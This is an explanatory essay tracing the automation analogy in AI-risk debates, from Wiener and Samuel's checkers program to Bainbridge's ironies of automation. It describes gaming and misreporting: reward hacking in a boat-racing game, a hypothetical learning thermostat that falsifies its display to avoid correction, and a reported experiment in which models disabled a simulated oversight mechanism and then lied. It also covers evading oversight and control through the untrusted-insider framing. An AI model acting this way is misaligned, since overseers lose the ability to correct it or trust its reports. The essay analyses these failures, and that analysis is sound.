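# How the automation analogy entered and shaped arguments about AI risk

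## What is being compared when AI is likened to automation

The automation analogy is the inference that artificial intelligence (AI) will fail, and that people can make it safe, in the ways engineers know from autopilots, process control and other automatic machinery. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists fire, first contact with aliens, climate change, the human brain and nuclear fission among the other things writers have compared to AI. Unlike first contact with aliens, automation has a long record of machines going wrong with a person nominally in charge.

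Writers have used that record to opposite ends. Some take it as a warning that more capable machines will do what simple ones already do, which is follow their settings when people wanted something else, but with worse results. Others find it reassuring, since engineers learned to cope with autopilots and can presumably do the same with AI. Two people named Wiener are part of this history. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician, warned in 1960 that fast machines would pursue the purpose their makers gave them and not the one they meant. Earl Wiener, an aviation psychologist, studied pilots in automated cockpits.

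### How an argument from analogy works

An argument from analogy starts from a familiar case and draws a conclusion about a new one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the form: a source S resembles a target T in certain known respects, and S has some further feature Q, so T also has Q or something like it. The conclusion never follows with certainty. For example, in 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid observed that other planets, like Earth, orbit the sun and spin on an axis, and that several have moons. He thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that they had inhabitants too.

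The philosopher Mary Hesse laid such arguments out in two columns, one for each case. Similarities run horizontally, from column to column. The links that matter more run vertically, inside a column, from the shared features to the inferred one. Reid's rows match nicely across, but nothing in his list shows that spinning on an axis has much to do with supporting life. Here is the automation analogy in the same layout:

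| | Automatic machinery (source) | AI systems (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | Works towards a setting that a person supplied | Works towards an instruction or a trained objective |
| Shared | Acts faster than its supervisor can check | Acts faster than its supervisor can check |
| Shared | A person watches and can step in | A person watches and can often step in |
| Inferred, about failure | Goes wrong in ways that engineers have catalogued | Will go wrong in the same ways |
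| Inferred, about remedy | Testing, fail-safes and clearer displays reduce harm | The same measures will reduce harm |

Listing more similarities between AI and automation would not by itself make the argument stronger. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, has the same formal properties as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Each relation holds between a thing and itself, runs in both directions and passes along a chain. Even though the relations match in all these ways, the fact that swans of one colour gather in groups is no reason to conclude that congruent line segments do.

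Paul Bartha's account of analogy requires a clear connection, in the known case, between the shared features and the inferred one, and no critical difference that would break that connection in the new case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this account with theories that measure overall similarity. For example, physicists once developed the theory of heat by analogy with a flowing fluid. Fluid flow depends on the fluid being conserved, so Hesse argued that the analogy was no longer acceptable once heat was found not to be conserved, however well the rest of it matched.

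Bartha's conditions apply differently to the last two rows of the table, which cover failures and remedies. Automatic machinery fails in familiar ways partly because designers must fix a goal in advance and cannot foresee every circumstance, and that reason seems to apply readily to AI. A circuit breaker, however, works because the current does nothing to avoid tripping it. If an AI system's behaviour depends on where its safeguards are, that reason does not apply, and the inference about remedies fails even though the inference about failures stands.

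The two uses of the analogy also need different amounts of support. Some analogical arguments are meant to make a conclusion probable, and others only to show that an idea deserves investigation. Darwin used his analogy between domestic breeding and natural selection only for the second purpose. That weaker standard is also enough for a warning about AI alone, but an assurance that existing safety methods will suffice, or a demand for very expensive precautions, needs stronger support.

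### Automation and the person who supervises it

*Automation*, a textbook chapter by Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025) on how people interact with computers, adopts a standard definition: automation is a device or system that does, wholly or partly, something that a person used to do or conceivably could do. Automatic gearboxes, thermostats and spell checkers qualify, as does a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text) when it summarises a report. By this definition most AI is automation, so no analogy is needed. But very little follows from the classification, because it covers systems as different as a spell checker and an autopilot, which have different kinds of accidents. The comparison that people argue about is between older machinery, whose rules a designer wrote down, and systems whose behaviour comes from a training process that developers cannot fully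 predict or control.

Automation rarely removes the person altogether. In *supervisory control*, a person sets goals for an automatic system, watches it and steps in when needed. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a US National Research Council workshop, divides the supervisor's work into a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the experience. Sheridan's short essay *Automation* (not the textbook chapter of the same title) adds diagnosing problems as a separate step. The workshop report's simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses a button to reopen the closing doors. Its most complex examples are power stations and aircraft, where the computer acts on new information with only general authorisation from the supervisor, and no supervisor can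 keep track of everything that happens.

Sheridan and Hennessy explain that engineers took the word "supervisory" from the management of human staff, in which a manager gives general directives and subordinates turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. So in the debate about whether AI resembles a machine or a mind, the older machinery used as the familiar case was itself partly understood by analogy with employees.

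### Alignment and misalignment

*Alignment* is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) quotes one definition as getting the AI to "try to do the right thing" by human standards. A claim that a system is aligned must also specify whose intentions it pursues. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) call a system aligned *to a party* if it pursues the objectives that party intends. A system could therefore be aligned to its developer while working against its user.

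*Misalignment*, broadly, is an AI system acting on aims or tendencies that its developers or users did not intend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this can happen. Developers may give the system a goal that only roughly matches the one they had in mind. In one experiment, human feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that they were right without making them more accurate. Alternatively, the system may draw the wrong general lesson from its training even when the goal is sound. Alignment is distinct from control, since developers might be able to control a misaligned system with enough safeguards.

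### Four ways for a supervised machine to fail

The words "misalignment" and "accident" are too coarse for testing an analogy. The notation below is for comparing what the writers in this history say, though none of them uses it. Let U stand for what people want and w for the true situation. The machine has its own versions of these, an objective Û and a picture of the situation ŵ, and it takes the action a that maximises Û given ŵ. The operator predicts that it will take action â. A household thermostat does not literally maximise anything, but it is enough to show the first three failures.

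The thermostat hangs in the hall and keeps it at 20 degrees, but the family wanted a warm bedroom. This is a *wrong purpose* (Û ≠ U), in which the machine succeeds at something nobody quite wanted. In a well-known case from AI research, a program learned to play a boat-racing game by circling forever to hit the same targets, because they gave points even if it never finished the race. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture.

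If the thermostat is placed directly above a radiator, it reads 24 degrees in a cold house and turns the heating off. Its objective is acceptable, but it has a *wrong model of the situation*, ŵ ≠ w. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), gives the larger example of an AI agent running a power grid that does not register that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads the line and causes a blackout.

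In the next case the device works perfectly, but the *operator has the wrong model of the machine*, â ≠ a. Someone comes home to a cold house and turns the dial to 30, expecting the rooms to warm up faster. A simple on-off thermostat runs the boiler longer at 30 than at 20, but no harder, so by bedtime the house is too hot. Sheridan and Hennessy regard the ability to predict the consequences of an action as fundamental to control. They locate this ability in both the computer's model and the operator's head, and either can be wrong while the other is right.

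The fourth failure is *resistance to correction*, in which the machine's choice takes account of how people would intervene and works against it. An ordinary thermostat cannot do this, so imagine one that learns by trial and error and earns a point for every hour at 23 degrees. Its owner prefers 21 and turns it down whenever the display shows more. Let p(x) be the chance that the owner intervenes after action x, and Û(x) the score the device would earn without interruption. If intervening wipes out the evening's score, the device does best by maximising (1 − p(x)) × Û(x). With an accurate display, ten hours of warmth and a 90 per cent chance of interruption give an expected score of 1. With the display stuck at 21, the same ten hours and a 10 per cent chance of interruption give an expected score of 9. The device ends up with a false display, and this requires neither malice nor any idea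 of its owner beyond a pattern in which evenings are interrupted.

Both halves of the definition are needed because a machine can meet one without the other. A car that slows down to give its driver time to take the wheel anticipates a likely intervention but helps it happen. A machine can also push against its operator without predicting what the operator will do. A reasonable test is to remove the chance of intervention and see whether the behaviour changes. For example, the imaginary thermostat's false display would serve no purpose while its owner is on holiday.

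The Boeing 737 MAX disaster is harder to classify than the thermostat case. Hornbæk and colleagues present it as an example of a user and an automatic system working toward opposing goals. Faulty sensor readings set off an anti-stall system that the pilots did not know about, and they counteracted it while trying to steady the aircraft. The textbook gets these facts right but assigns the accident to the wrong kind of failure. In the notation, the purposes hardly differed, since pilots do not want to stall either. The system had a false ŵ because of the sensor readings, and the pilots had a false â because they did not know about the system. The system also did not choose its commands by anticipating the pilots' resistance.

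Different pairs of Û and ŵ can produce the same action, so behaviour alone does not always show which one is wrong. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent trained to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Its objective may have become "reach that place" (a wrong purpose), or perhaps it was still aiming at coins but had an outdated belief about where they were (a wrong model). Bengio and colleagues take the first view. They are probably right, since an agent aiming at coins should pick one up when it comes across it, but reaching that conclusion takes an observation and an argument beyond the fact that the agent went to the old spot.

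### Disagreement about facts, or about which failure they show

Writers on AI safety categorize failures differently. An essay on AI as "normal technology" from the Knight First Amendment Institute uses "misalignment" only for systems that work as designed or commanded, but whose design or command did not match what people intended. Shah and colleagues call a system misaligned if it knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, and they call unknowing harm a "mistake". However, they stretch "knowingly" to include a system that training has taught to "honestly believe" that a harmful action is good. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), lists both misalignment and "resistance to goal modification" as sources of lost control.

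Sorting AI risks by outcome is no easier. In *Misalignment and misuse*, Grace (2020) imagines a businessman, Bob, who buys an AI strategist that will save his firm, though he suspects that such systems will control everything within a few centuries. If they do, the outcome is misuse, because Bob chose it knowingly, and also misalignment, because it satisfies the machines' values. It is arguably also an accident on the part of the legislators who left the choice to Bob.

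The choice of category affects what people do. Shah and colleagues set mistakes aside because they hold that standard safety engineering, such as testing, can drastically reduce the risk when there is no adversary. For misalignment, they borrow from computer security and treat the AI as an untrusted insider. Uuk and colleagues also consider a system that resists correction qualitatively harder to recover from than one that is only unpredictable. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that an over-literal system would fail early tests long before anyone trusted it with important decisions, and it calls deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one.

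When one writer calls an AI failure ordinary automation trouble and another calls it something new, they may disagree about the facts or about which failure the facts show. Some of the dispute is factual. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for loss of control only "weakly plausible", largely because the experiments were artificial. But readers can also agree on the facts and disagree about the failure. Bengio and colleagues report an experiment in which models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and made false statements when confronted. One reader sees a machine carrying out a reckless instruction literally, which is the old problem of giving a machine the wrong purpose. Another sees resistance, because disabling the oversight and then denying it would be pointless unless somebody might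 step in. If they instead disagreed about whether the prospect of intervention had shaped the models' choices, researchers could rerun the experiment with nobody in a position to interfere and compare the results.

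## Norbert Wiener on machines that pursue literal goals, and Arthur Samuel's reply

The best-known warning about giving a machine the wrong purpose comes from a lecture that Norbert Wiener, a professor of mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave in Chicago in December 1959. During the Second World War he had worked on a theory of prediction for aiming anti-aircraft guns, and he later coined the word "cybernetics" for the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *Science* printed the lecture in May 1960 and a refutation by Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, that September. Wiener had cited checkers programs that beat their own programmer, and Samuel had written the best-known one.

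### Why an off switch is not enough

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that machines can go beyond some of the limits of the people who design them, which can make them dangerous as well as effective. He rejected the popular opinion that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in. He also rejected the conclusion people drew from it, that humans can interfere with any machine they have made whenever they like.

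The danger Wiener described does not depend on machines being cleverer than people, because it comes from how much faster they work over a limited range of tasks. He conceded that we may eventually be able to understand every element of a machine's behaviour, but we may only understand how it did its job long after it has finished. Drivers have the same problem on a smaller scale, since a car may hit a wall before the driver can see it and react.

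He then turned to games, because game-playing machines had begun to learn. The simplest kind scores each legal move using fixed weights for factors such as captured pieces and mobility, then picks the move with the highest score. A learning machine also periodically reviews the record of past games and looks for the weights that would have fitted the wins better than the losses. He reported that such machines could outplay their programmer at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of play. He concluded that they "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has made them".

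Wiener then moved from checkers to nuclear war. He thought it quite possible that learning machines would come to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. But a learning machine needs a record to learn from, and enough real nuclear wars to supply one would probably wipe out humanity first. The machine would have to train on war games, and somebody would have to write the rules for winning them. If those rules do not match what the country really wants, the machine may find a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" and sacrifices everything else, including the nation's survival. This argument is better than a general complaint about careless instructions because it explains that the mistake would be hard to avoid when nobody has the experience needed to check the rules.

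Norbert Wiener next compared machines to slaves. Slaveholders wanted slaves who were intelligent enough to be useful and also obedient, but he wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He imagined a Greek philosopher enslaved to a less intelligent Roman and quietly running his master's affairs. He thought that as machines improve, the takeover predicted by the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler comes nearer. This is the weakest step in the article, because the Greek had desires of his own before he was enslaved, and Wiener does not explain how a machine would acquire any.

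Norbert Wiener's argument about control is much stronger, and it rests on a comparison with locomotor ataxia. A patient with this disorder may have healthy muscles and motor nerves but be unable to stand, because the brain lacks the signal from muscles and tendons that shows where the body is and whether it is about to fall. Ataxia can therefore disable a person as badly as paralysis. In the same way, people may have a switch that would stop a machine and still fail to stop it, because they find out too late that they should have used it.

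### The condition in the sentence about purpose

Norbert Wiener's article then turns to *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, in which a boy enchants a broom to carry water, cannot stop it, and has nearly drowned when his master comes home. Wiener first uses the tale to make a point about time. If the boy had needed to look up the charm in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it. Wiener then offers the story as one of many tales in which magic is literal-minded.

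Wiener's main example of magic that grants wishes literally was W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*. A father wishes on a talisman for £200. An official from the factory where the father's son works then reports that the machinery has killed the son and that the company is sending £200 as a consolation. The father uses his second wish to ask for his son back, and a ghost knocks at the door. He uses the third to send it away.

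The article also lists the Arabian Nights tale of the fisherman who opens a sealed bottle and finds a genie that has vowed to kill him. This tale does not belong with the others, because the genie is hostile and the fisherman has made no wish for it to misread.

Norbert Wiener gave a reason for thinking that fairy tales apply to machines, even though they are not evidence about them. He expected disaster "wherever two agencies essentially foreign to each other" work towards a common purpose and communicate incompletely about what it is. A neighbour who lent £200 to the father in "The Monkey's Paw" would know without being told that he would rather keep his son, but a request to a talisman or a machine would have to say so. This is the vertical link that Mary Hesse looked for in an analogy, since in both cases an incomplete request to an alien helper leads to an unwelcome result.

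The sentence people remember the article for comes next, and later writers have often quoted it without its first half, which sets a condition. Wiener was describing cases in which we start a machine and then "cannot efficiently interfere" with it, because it acts so quickly and irreversibly that we lack the "data" to step in before it has finished. In those cases, he wrote, "we had better be quite sure" that the machine's purpose is the one we actually want, and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

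Wiener's sentence joins two failures, the wrong purpose and the lack of timely supervision. The word "data" carries over the point about ataxia. The people in charge may have the power to stop the machine but lack the information that would make them use it. The demand to be "quite sure" of the purpose applies when nobody can correct the machine in time. He did not write that every machine needs a perfect statement of what people want, which would be a much stricter requirement that even simple machines such as thermostats could not meet.

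### The bottle factory with numbers

His one industrial example has the same two parts. If an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, the factory may bankrupt him with bottles that nobody will buy, made before he finds out that he "should have stopped production six months earlier". The article gives no figures, so the ones below are invented. Each bottle costs 5 cents to make, the bottles that sell just cover their own cost, and the owner can afford to lose $150,000. Demand has collapsed to 200,000 bottles a month. The unsold stock is then

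(output per month − sales per month) × months until the owner notices.

| Invented case | Output per month | Sales per month | Months until the owner notices | Unsold bottles | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum output, late news | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 6 | 4,800,000 | $240,000 |
| Maximum output, monthly stock count | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 1 | 800,000 | $40,000 |
| Output matched to sales, late news | 200,000 | 200,000 | 6 | 0 | $0 |
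| Maximum output, factory ten times faster, monthly stock count | 10,000,000 | 200,000 | 1 | 9,800,000 | $490,000 |

The first owner notices nothing for half a year and goes bankrupt. Either a monthly stock count or a better purpose for the factory would have saved him, even without the other. The better purpose, matching output to sales, works only if the sales figures reach the factory. In the last row, monthly counts don't save the owner because he goes bankrupt in about nine days. Whether supervision is timely depends on how fast the machine is, which is why Norbert Wiener named the mismatch between human and machine time scales as one of the chief causes of danger.

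The factory's objective is output and the owner's is profit, so the factory plainly has the wrong purpose. The owner understands the machine, since he knows that it makes bottles, but he lacks current information about the market. The factory also doesn't resist correction, since it would stop as soon as he told it to.

### What "literal-minded" meant in 1950, 1954 and 1964

Norbert Wiener had used these tales for at least a decade, but the lesson he drew from them changed. In 1949 *The New York Times* asked him for an essay on the coming machine age and rejected two drafts. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, the second draft already included the Monkey's Paw and a prediction that machines would do what we asked, even when we should have asked for something else.

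A year later Norbert Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, directed his warning mainly at people. The historian Steve Heims, who introduced a later reprint, quotes the first edition's protest against "this inhuman use of human beings". That edition attacked organisations in which all orders come from above and none return, and it warned against a "purely selfish exploitation" of the new machines. Heims describes the revised edition of 1954 as more philosophical and less political, with several chapters almost unchanged.

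In the 1954 text, Norbert Wiener wrote that a decision-making machine without the power to learn "will be completely literal-minded", and that people should not let it decide anything until they have examined the laws by which it acts. He called this the Monkey's Paw type and contrasted it with the Bottled Djinnee type, which learns and need not make decisions that we would have made or would accept. He kept the two stories separate here, using the genie to represent a machine with too much independence.

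He also explained how that independence could arise. Designers can build a rule into a learning machine as a *constraint*, which the machine cannot change, or as a *preference*, which it can. Unless they build in the rules of chess as constraints, a chess machine that learns may turn without notice into a machine doing some other task. In the same chapter, he extends the warning to "machines of flesh and blood", such as armies, government bureaus and corporations, which also give wrong answers to people who ask the wrong questions.

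Ten years later, Norbert Wiener no longer linked being literal with being unable to learn. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), he wrote that magic gives you "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for", and that automation, especially automation that learns, will probably be "similarly literal-minded". The word now describes how a machine treats its goal, so a learning machine can be inventive about the means and still ignore everything its instructions leave out. For example, a war-game machine will pursue victory even if that means exterminating its own side, unless the programmer has included survival in the definition of victory.

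Only the 1964 meaning fits a wrong purpose as the term is used here. The 1954 meaning is looser, because a rigid rule can go wrong either by aiming at the wrong thing or by meeting a situation its author did not foresee. Aviation researchers later took the second reading. Machines that learned to play checkers probably contributed to the change in meaning. In 1954 Wiener thought the time "not yet ripe" for a chess machine that learned. By 1960 he could point to learning machines that played checkers and combined a fixed goal with unexpected play.

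*God and Golem* also spells out what the 1960 sentence only implied in its condition. People usually get what they want through feedback, comparing each intermediate result with what they expected. Because "the feedback goes through us", we can turn back. If designers build the feedback into a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished, the chances of catastrophe rise sharply. Norbert Wiener remarked that he would hate to take the first ride in a car steered by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle he could use to take over before it hit a tree.

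Wiener doubted that fail-safe devices would be enough, because they do very little against a danger that nobody has recognised. An engineer can design a pump to empty itself instead of exploding when it breaks down, but only because the engineer already knows that pumps can explode. Wiener therefore called the technique perhaps necessary, but not sufficient. He suggested keeping an expert inside the process. A translation program could offer several versions of each sentence for a human translator to choose from, and a diagnostic program could pick out findings for a doctor, who would complete the diagnosis.

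### How Samuel's checkers program learned

Samuel worked on his checkers program in his spare time. In 1955 he finished the first version that could learn, and in February 1956 he showed it on television. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes the program in enough detail for readers to test what he and Wiener later said about it.

The program looked a few moves ahead, gave each resulting position a score, and assumed that its opponent would always pick the reply that was worst for it. The score was a weighted sum:

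score = piece advantage + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₆x₁₆

Each x measured a feature of the position, such as mobility, and each w was the weight of that feature. Samuel supplied a list of 38 features, and the program used 16 at a time. He did not specify how important each feature was, or even whether it was good or bad to have.

Samuel's program compared two of its own estimates. It saved the score of its current position, and after the next pair of moves it calculated a new score by looking ahead again. Samuel called the difference *delta*. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a position scored 4 and that one turn later the look-ahead gave 10. Delta is then +6, so the first estimate was too low, and the features that had counted in the program's favour deserved more weight. If delta was negative, the features that had counted against the program deserved more weight.

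The program did not change the weights directly. For each feature it kept a running figure C, which recorded how often the sign of that feature's contribution agreed with the sign of delta:

new C = old C + (s − old C) / N

Here s is +1 when the signs agree and −1 when they differ, and N grows in steps from 16 to 256, so each move counts for less as the program gains experience. With C at 0.5 and N at 16, an agreement raises C to about 0.53 and a disagreement lowers it to about 0.41. The program gave the maximum weight to the feature with the largest C and smaller weights to the others, in steps of powers of two. If C turned negative, the program reversed the feature's sign. After every move, it gave a mark to the feature with the lowest C. Once a feature had eight marks, the program moved it to the bottom of a reserve list and replaced it with another.

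For practice the program played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, and Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. Three failures to win were taken as a sign that Alpha's weights were poor, and the program then set the leading one to zero. Alpha won 16 of the first 28 games and lost 12. The play was very poor at first, but by the end people called the program "a better-than-average player". It still could not win an endgame with two kings against one in a double corner.

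The program's learning could not change the rule that a player who cannot move has lost, or the piece-advantage term, which counted it as good to have more pieces than the opponent. Samuel explained that the experimenter has to fix the sign of this term because it is "one of the instructions to the machine defining its task". If the experimenter reverses the sign, the program plays "give-away" checkers, in which it tries to lose its pieces, and learning only makes it better at losing them.

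A footnote in the same paper describes another way the learning could go wrong. The program improved by making its present score agree with its later score, and it could have made the two agree perfectly by using only features that never change. It might, for example, "count the squares on the checkerboard". Delta, the difference between the two scores, would then always be zero, and the program would have learned nothing about checkers. Samuel noted that the piece-advantage term, which he forced the program to keep, ruled this out. His 1959 footnote anticipated what researchers would now call reward hacking.

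### Samuel's refutation, and what checkers can settle

Samuel's reply in *Science* defended the opinion that Norbert Wiener had told people to abandon. In the central passage, reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie", does not work by magic and "does not possess a will", and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that a machine's apparent intentions are those of the programmer, "as specified in advance", or "subsidiary intentions" that the machine derives from them by rules the programmer also specified. Anyone who disagrees, he argued, must either believe in magic or hold that the human will is an illusion too.

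Wiener and Samuel agreed that a computer could learn to play checkers better than the person who programmed it. Samuel had announced this himself, and he gave the time required as "8 or 10 hours of machine-playing time". Wiener put it at 10 to 20 hours, then changed it to "a day or so" in *God and Golem*. Neither argument depends on the difference, but it does suggest that Wiener was not working closely from Samuel's paper.

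The program's victory over Samuel proves less than it seems to. Norbert Wiener admitted in 1964 that Samuel was no expert at checkers and could beat the program again after some instruction and practice. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* later called the work a milestone in artificial intelligence but added that the program never lived up to its billing.

Norbert Wiener also argued that Samuel could easily have beaten the program if he had foreseen all its habits. This does not follow, because the designer of a pocket calculator knows exactly how it does long division and is still worse at it. The record of those first 28 games is better evidence of unforeseen behaviour, since Samuel could not have written down the sequence of changes beforehand. The program discarded and replaced 29 features, at least 20 different features held the top weight at some point, and two of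 these returned to the top with their signs reversed.

Whether this counts as originality depends on what "put in" means. Samuel put in the features, the learning rule and the goal, and he had found no satisfactory way for the program to invent its own features. He did not put in the weights, since he did not know them. His slogan is therefore true of the learning procedure but not of the weights it found. Norbert Wiener needed only the second point, because a supervisor who does not know the weights cannot predict the program's moves.

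Samuel was right that his own program had no will. Its goal came from him, it could not change that goal, and nothing in its play suggests a wish to dominate anyone. His argument answers the worry about the hostile genie and the clever Greek slave, but it does not address the Monkey's Paw or the bottle factory, which have no will either. The trouble there lies in the phrase "as specified in advance". If a programmer who means to write ordinary checkers types a minus sign by mistake, the program will practise giving its pieces away without malfunctioning. Its apparent intention will be exactly what the programmer specified and the opposite of what the programmer intended. Samuel equates what is specified with what is intended, and Norbert Wiener's warning was about the gap between them.

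Checkers gives much less support to the claim that learning machines escape control. The IBM computer took about half a minute per move and printed out what it was doing. When the learning went astray, Samuel could intervene by hand and restore the program to an earlier state. The action was neither fast nor irrevocable, so the condition in Norbert Wiener's sentence did not hold. There was also little doubt about the purpose, since everyone knows what it means to win at checkers, as Wiener pointed out in *God and Golem*. The example shows that a machine can surprise its maker while pursuing a goal that its maker fixed, but it cannot show what happens when the goal is wrong and nobody notices in time.

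Samuel did not change his mind. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Nearly twenty years later, Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, wrote that Norbert Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and that the benefits of computers had since shown these fears to be largely unjustified. Those benefits were real, but, as Samuel observed, they came mostly from storing and processing information, and not from machines that acted irrevocably before anyone could check them. He was commenting on a 1952 paper by Wiener, which he praised as level-headed compared with Wiener's later work. In that paper, Wiener had denied that machines threaten us with an independent will. He wrote that the danger, as in the bottle factory, was "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings".

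## Lisanne Bainbridge on the operator left to supervise

In 1964 Norbert Wiener suggested keeping an expert in the process, such as a doctor who completes a machine's diagnosis. He did not ask how years of only completing diagnoses would affect the doctor. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, answered that question for the operators of industrial plants in her five-page paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Strauch, in a tribute also titled *Ironies of Automation*, reports that Google Scholar listed 1,800 works citing her by November 2016.

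Bainbridge uses "irony" to mean an arrangement that produces the opposite of what people expect. Engineers automate a plant partly to escape human weakness, but more may depend on the operator as the controls become more advanced. Strauch, a retired accident investigator, places her paper in the aftermath of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. Investigators had found that operator errors contributed to the accident, and some managers, designers and regulators wanted to remove operators altogether.

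### From leftover tasks to an impossible one

Bainbridge starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and automates everything he or she can specify. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary mix with little support for any of them. Most of this work is monitoring the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, taking over or calling someone more experienced.

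Taking over a process from automatic control requires manual skill. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level with few adjustments, and the output settles smoothly, while under a novice it swings back and forth around the target. But manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. Such an operator may set the process swinging, and then cannot easily tell whether the original fault or clumsy corrections are causing the swings. Operators take over when something is already wrong with the plant and it needs better handling than usual.

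Operators also retrieve knowledge less easily when they use it less often, and they learn how a plant behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Even a well-trained operator needs to know what the process is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who has to take over in a hurry doesn't have that time.

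Bainbridge argued that even a highly motivated operator who only has to watch cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the system, but then somebody must notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

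Bainbridge's last step was to argue that a person who monitors a computer's decisions "has been given an impossible task". If engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer will make it faster than a person, using more variables and more precise criteria. Nobody can then check in real time that the computer is following its rules, so the operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. But if the plant uses a computer because human judgement is inadequate for the job, an operator who disagrees with the computer has no good way to tell which decision is right.

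"Impossible" is a little too strong, since recognising a bad result can be easier than finding a good decision. An operator who could never have calculated the best feed rate for a reactor can still see that the reactor is overheating. Bainbridge's conclusion is most convincing when a bad decision looks like a good one until it is too late to reverse.

### How a working controller can hide a fault

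Bainbridge wrote that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for each change, so that no trend appears until the process is beyond control.

In an invented example, a tank supplies 60 litres a minute to a plant, and its inlet valve can admit up to 100. The tank springs a leak that grows by 5 litres a minute every hour. If an operator has set the valve by hand to 60, the level starts to fall within the first hour, while the leak is still small. An automatic controller opens the valve a little further each time the level dips, so it holds the level steady for eight hours, until the leak reaches 40 litres a minute and the valve is fully open. The level then starts to fall. By the ninth hour the tank is losing a net 5 litres a minute, the same as after one hour under manual control, but the leak is nine times as large and there is no spare inflow.

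The controller in this example has an acceptable objective and an accurate reading of the level, and it does what its designer intended. The operator makes the mistake, by assuming that a steady level means nothing is wrong with the tank. Bainbridge proposed that the automatic system also monitor for unusual movements of the variables, which here would mean an alarm on the valve position. She also drew on Earl Wiener and his co-author R. E. Curry to argue that automatic systems "should fail obviously" rather than decline gradually in performance.

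Bainbridge's requirement for decision-making computers was more demanding. If a person must check the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to use methods and criteria the person can follow, and work at a rate they can keep up with, even when another method would be technically more efficient. Otherwise an operator who doubts a decision cannot trace back through the steps to find where the disagreement began.

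For the other problems, Bainbridge suggested a period of hands-on control in each shift, or practice on simulators, though no simulator can include a fault that nobody has thought of. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant should shut itself down. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, the process should not be built.

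### The evidence, then and since

Bainbridge relied on earlier comparisons of novice and experienced process operators, research into vigilance (sustained attention to rare signals), and her own reasoning, and reported no new experiment. She described a plant she knew of where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She gave no source for the claim that manual skills fade. She cited Norman Mackworth's 1950 work on vigilance, but a decline in how many signals people detect does not make effective watching impossible. Strauch describes the same research more cautiously, as showing that visual monitoring deteriorates after about 30 minutes.

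She also included results that complicated her case. In one set of studies, people controlled a single loop better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a busier cockpit simulator. Strauch mentions an experiment by Wickens and Kessel that supports Bainbridge more directly, though it is not in her references. Operators in that experiment detected system failures better when they controlled the system by hand than when they monitored an automatic one.

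Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how people monitor an automatic system alongside other work. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. In some conditions the routine's reliability stayed the same, either high or low, and in others it alternated between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people were much worse at detecting the routine's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, regardless of the routine's reliability.

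People with several tasks may turn to the ones that seem to need them, which is sensible until the routine misses something. This may be a better explanation than attention simply running out, which does not fit the result for monitoring alone. That result does not refute Bainbridge, though, because the sessions lasted no longer than her half-hour limit, and operators of a real plant may wait far longer for a fault.

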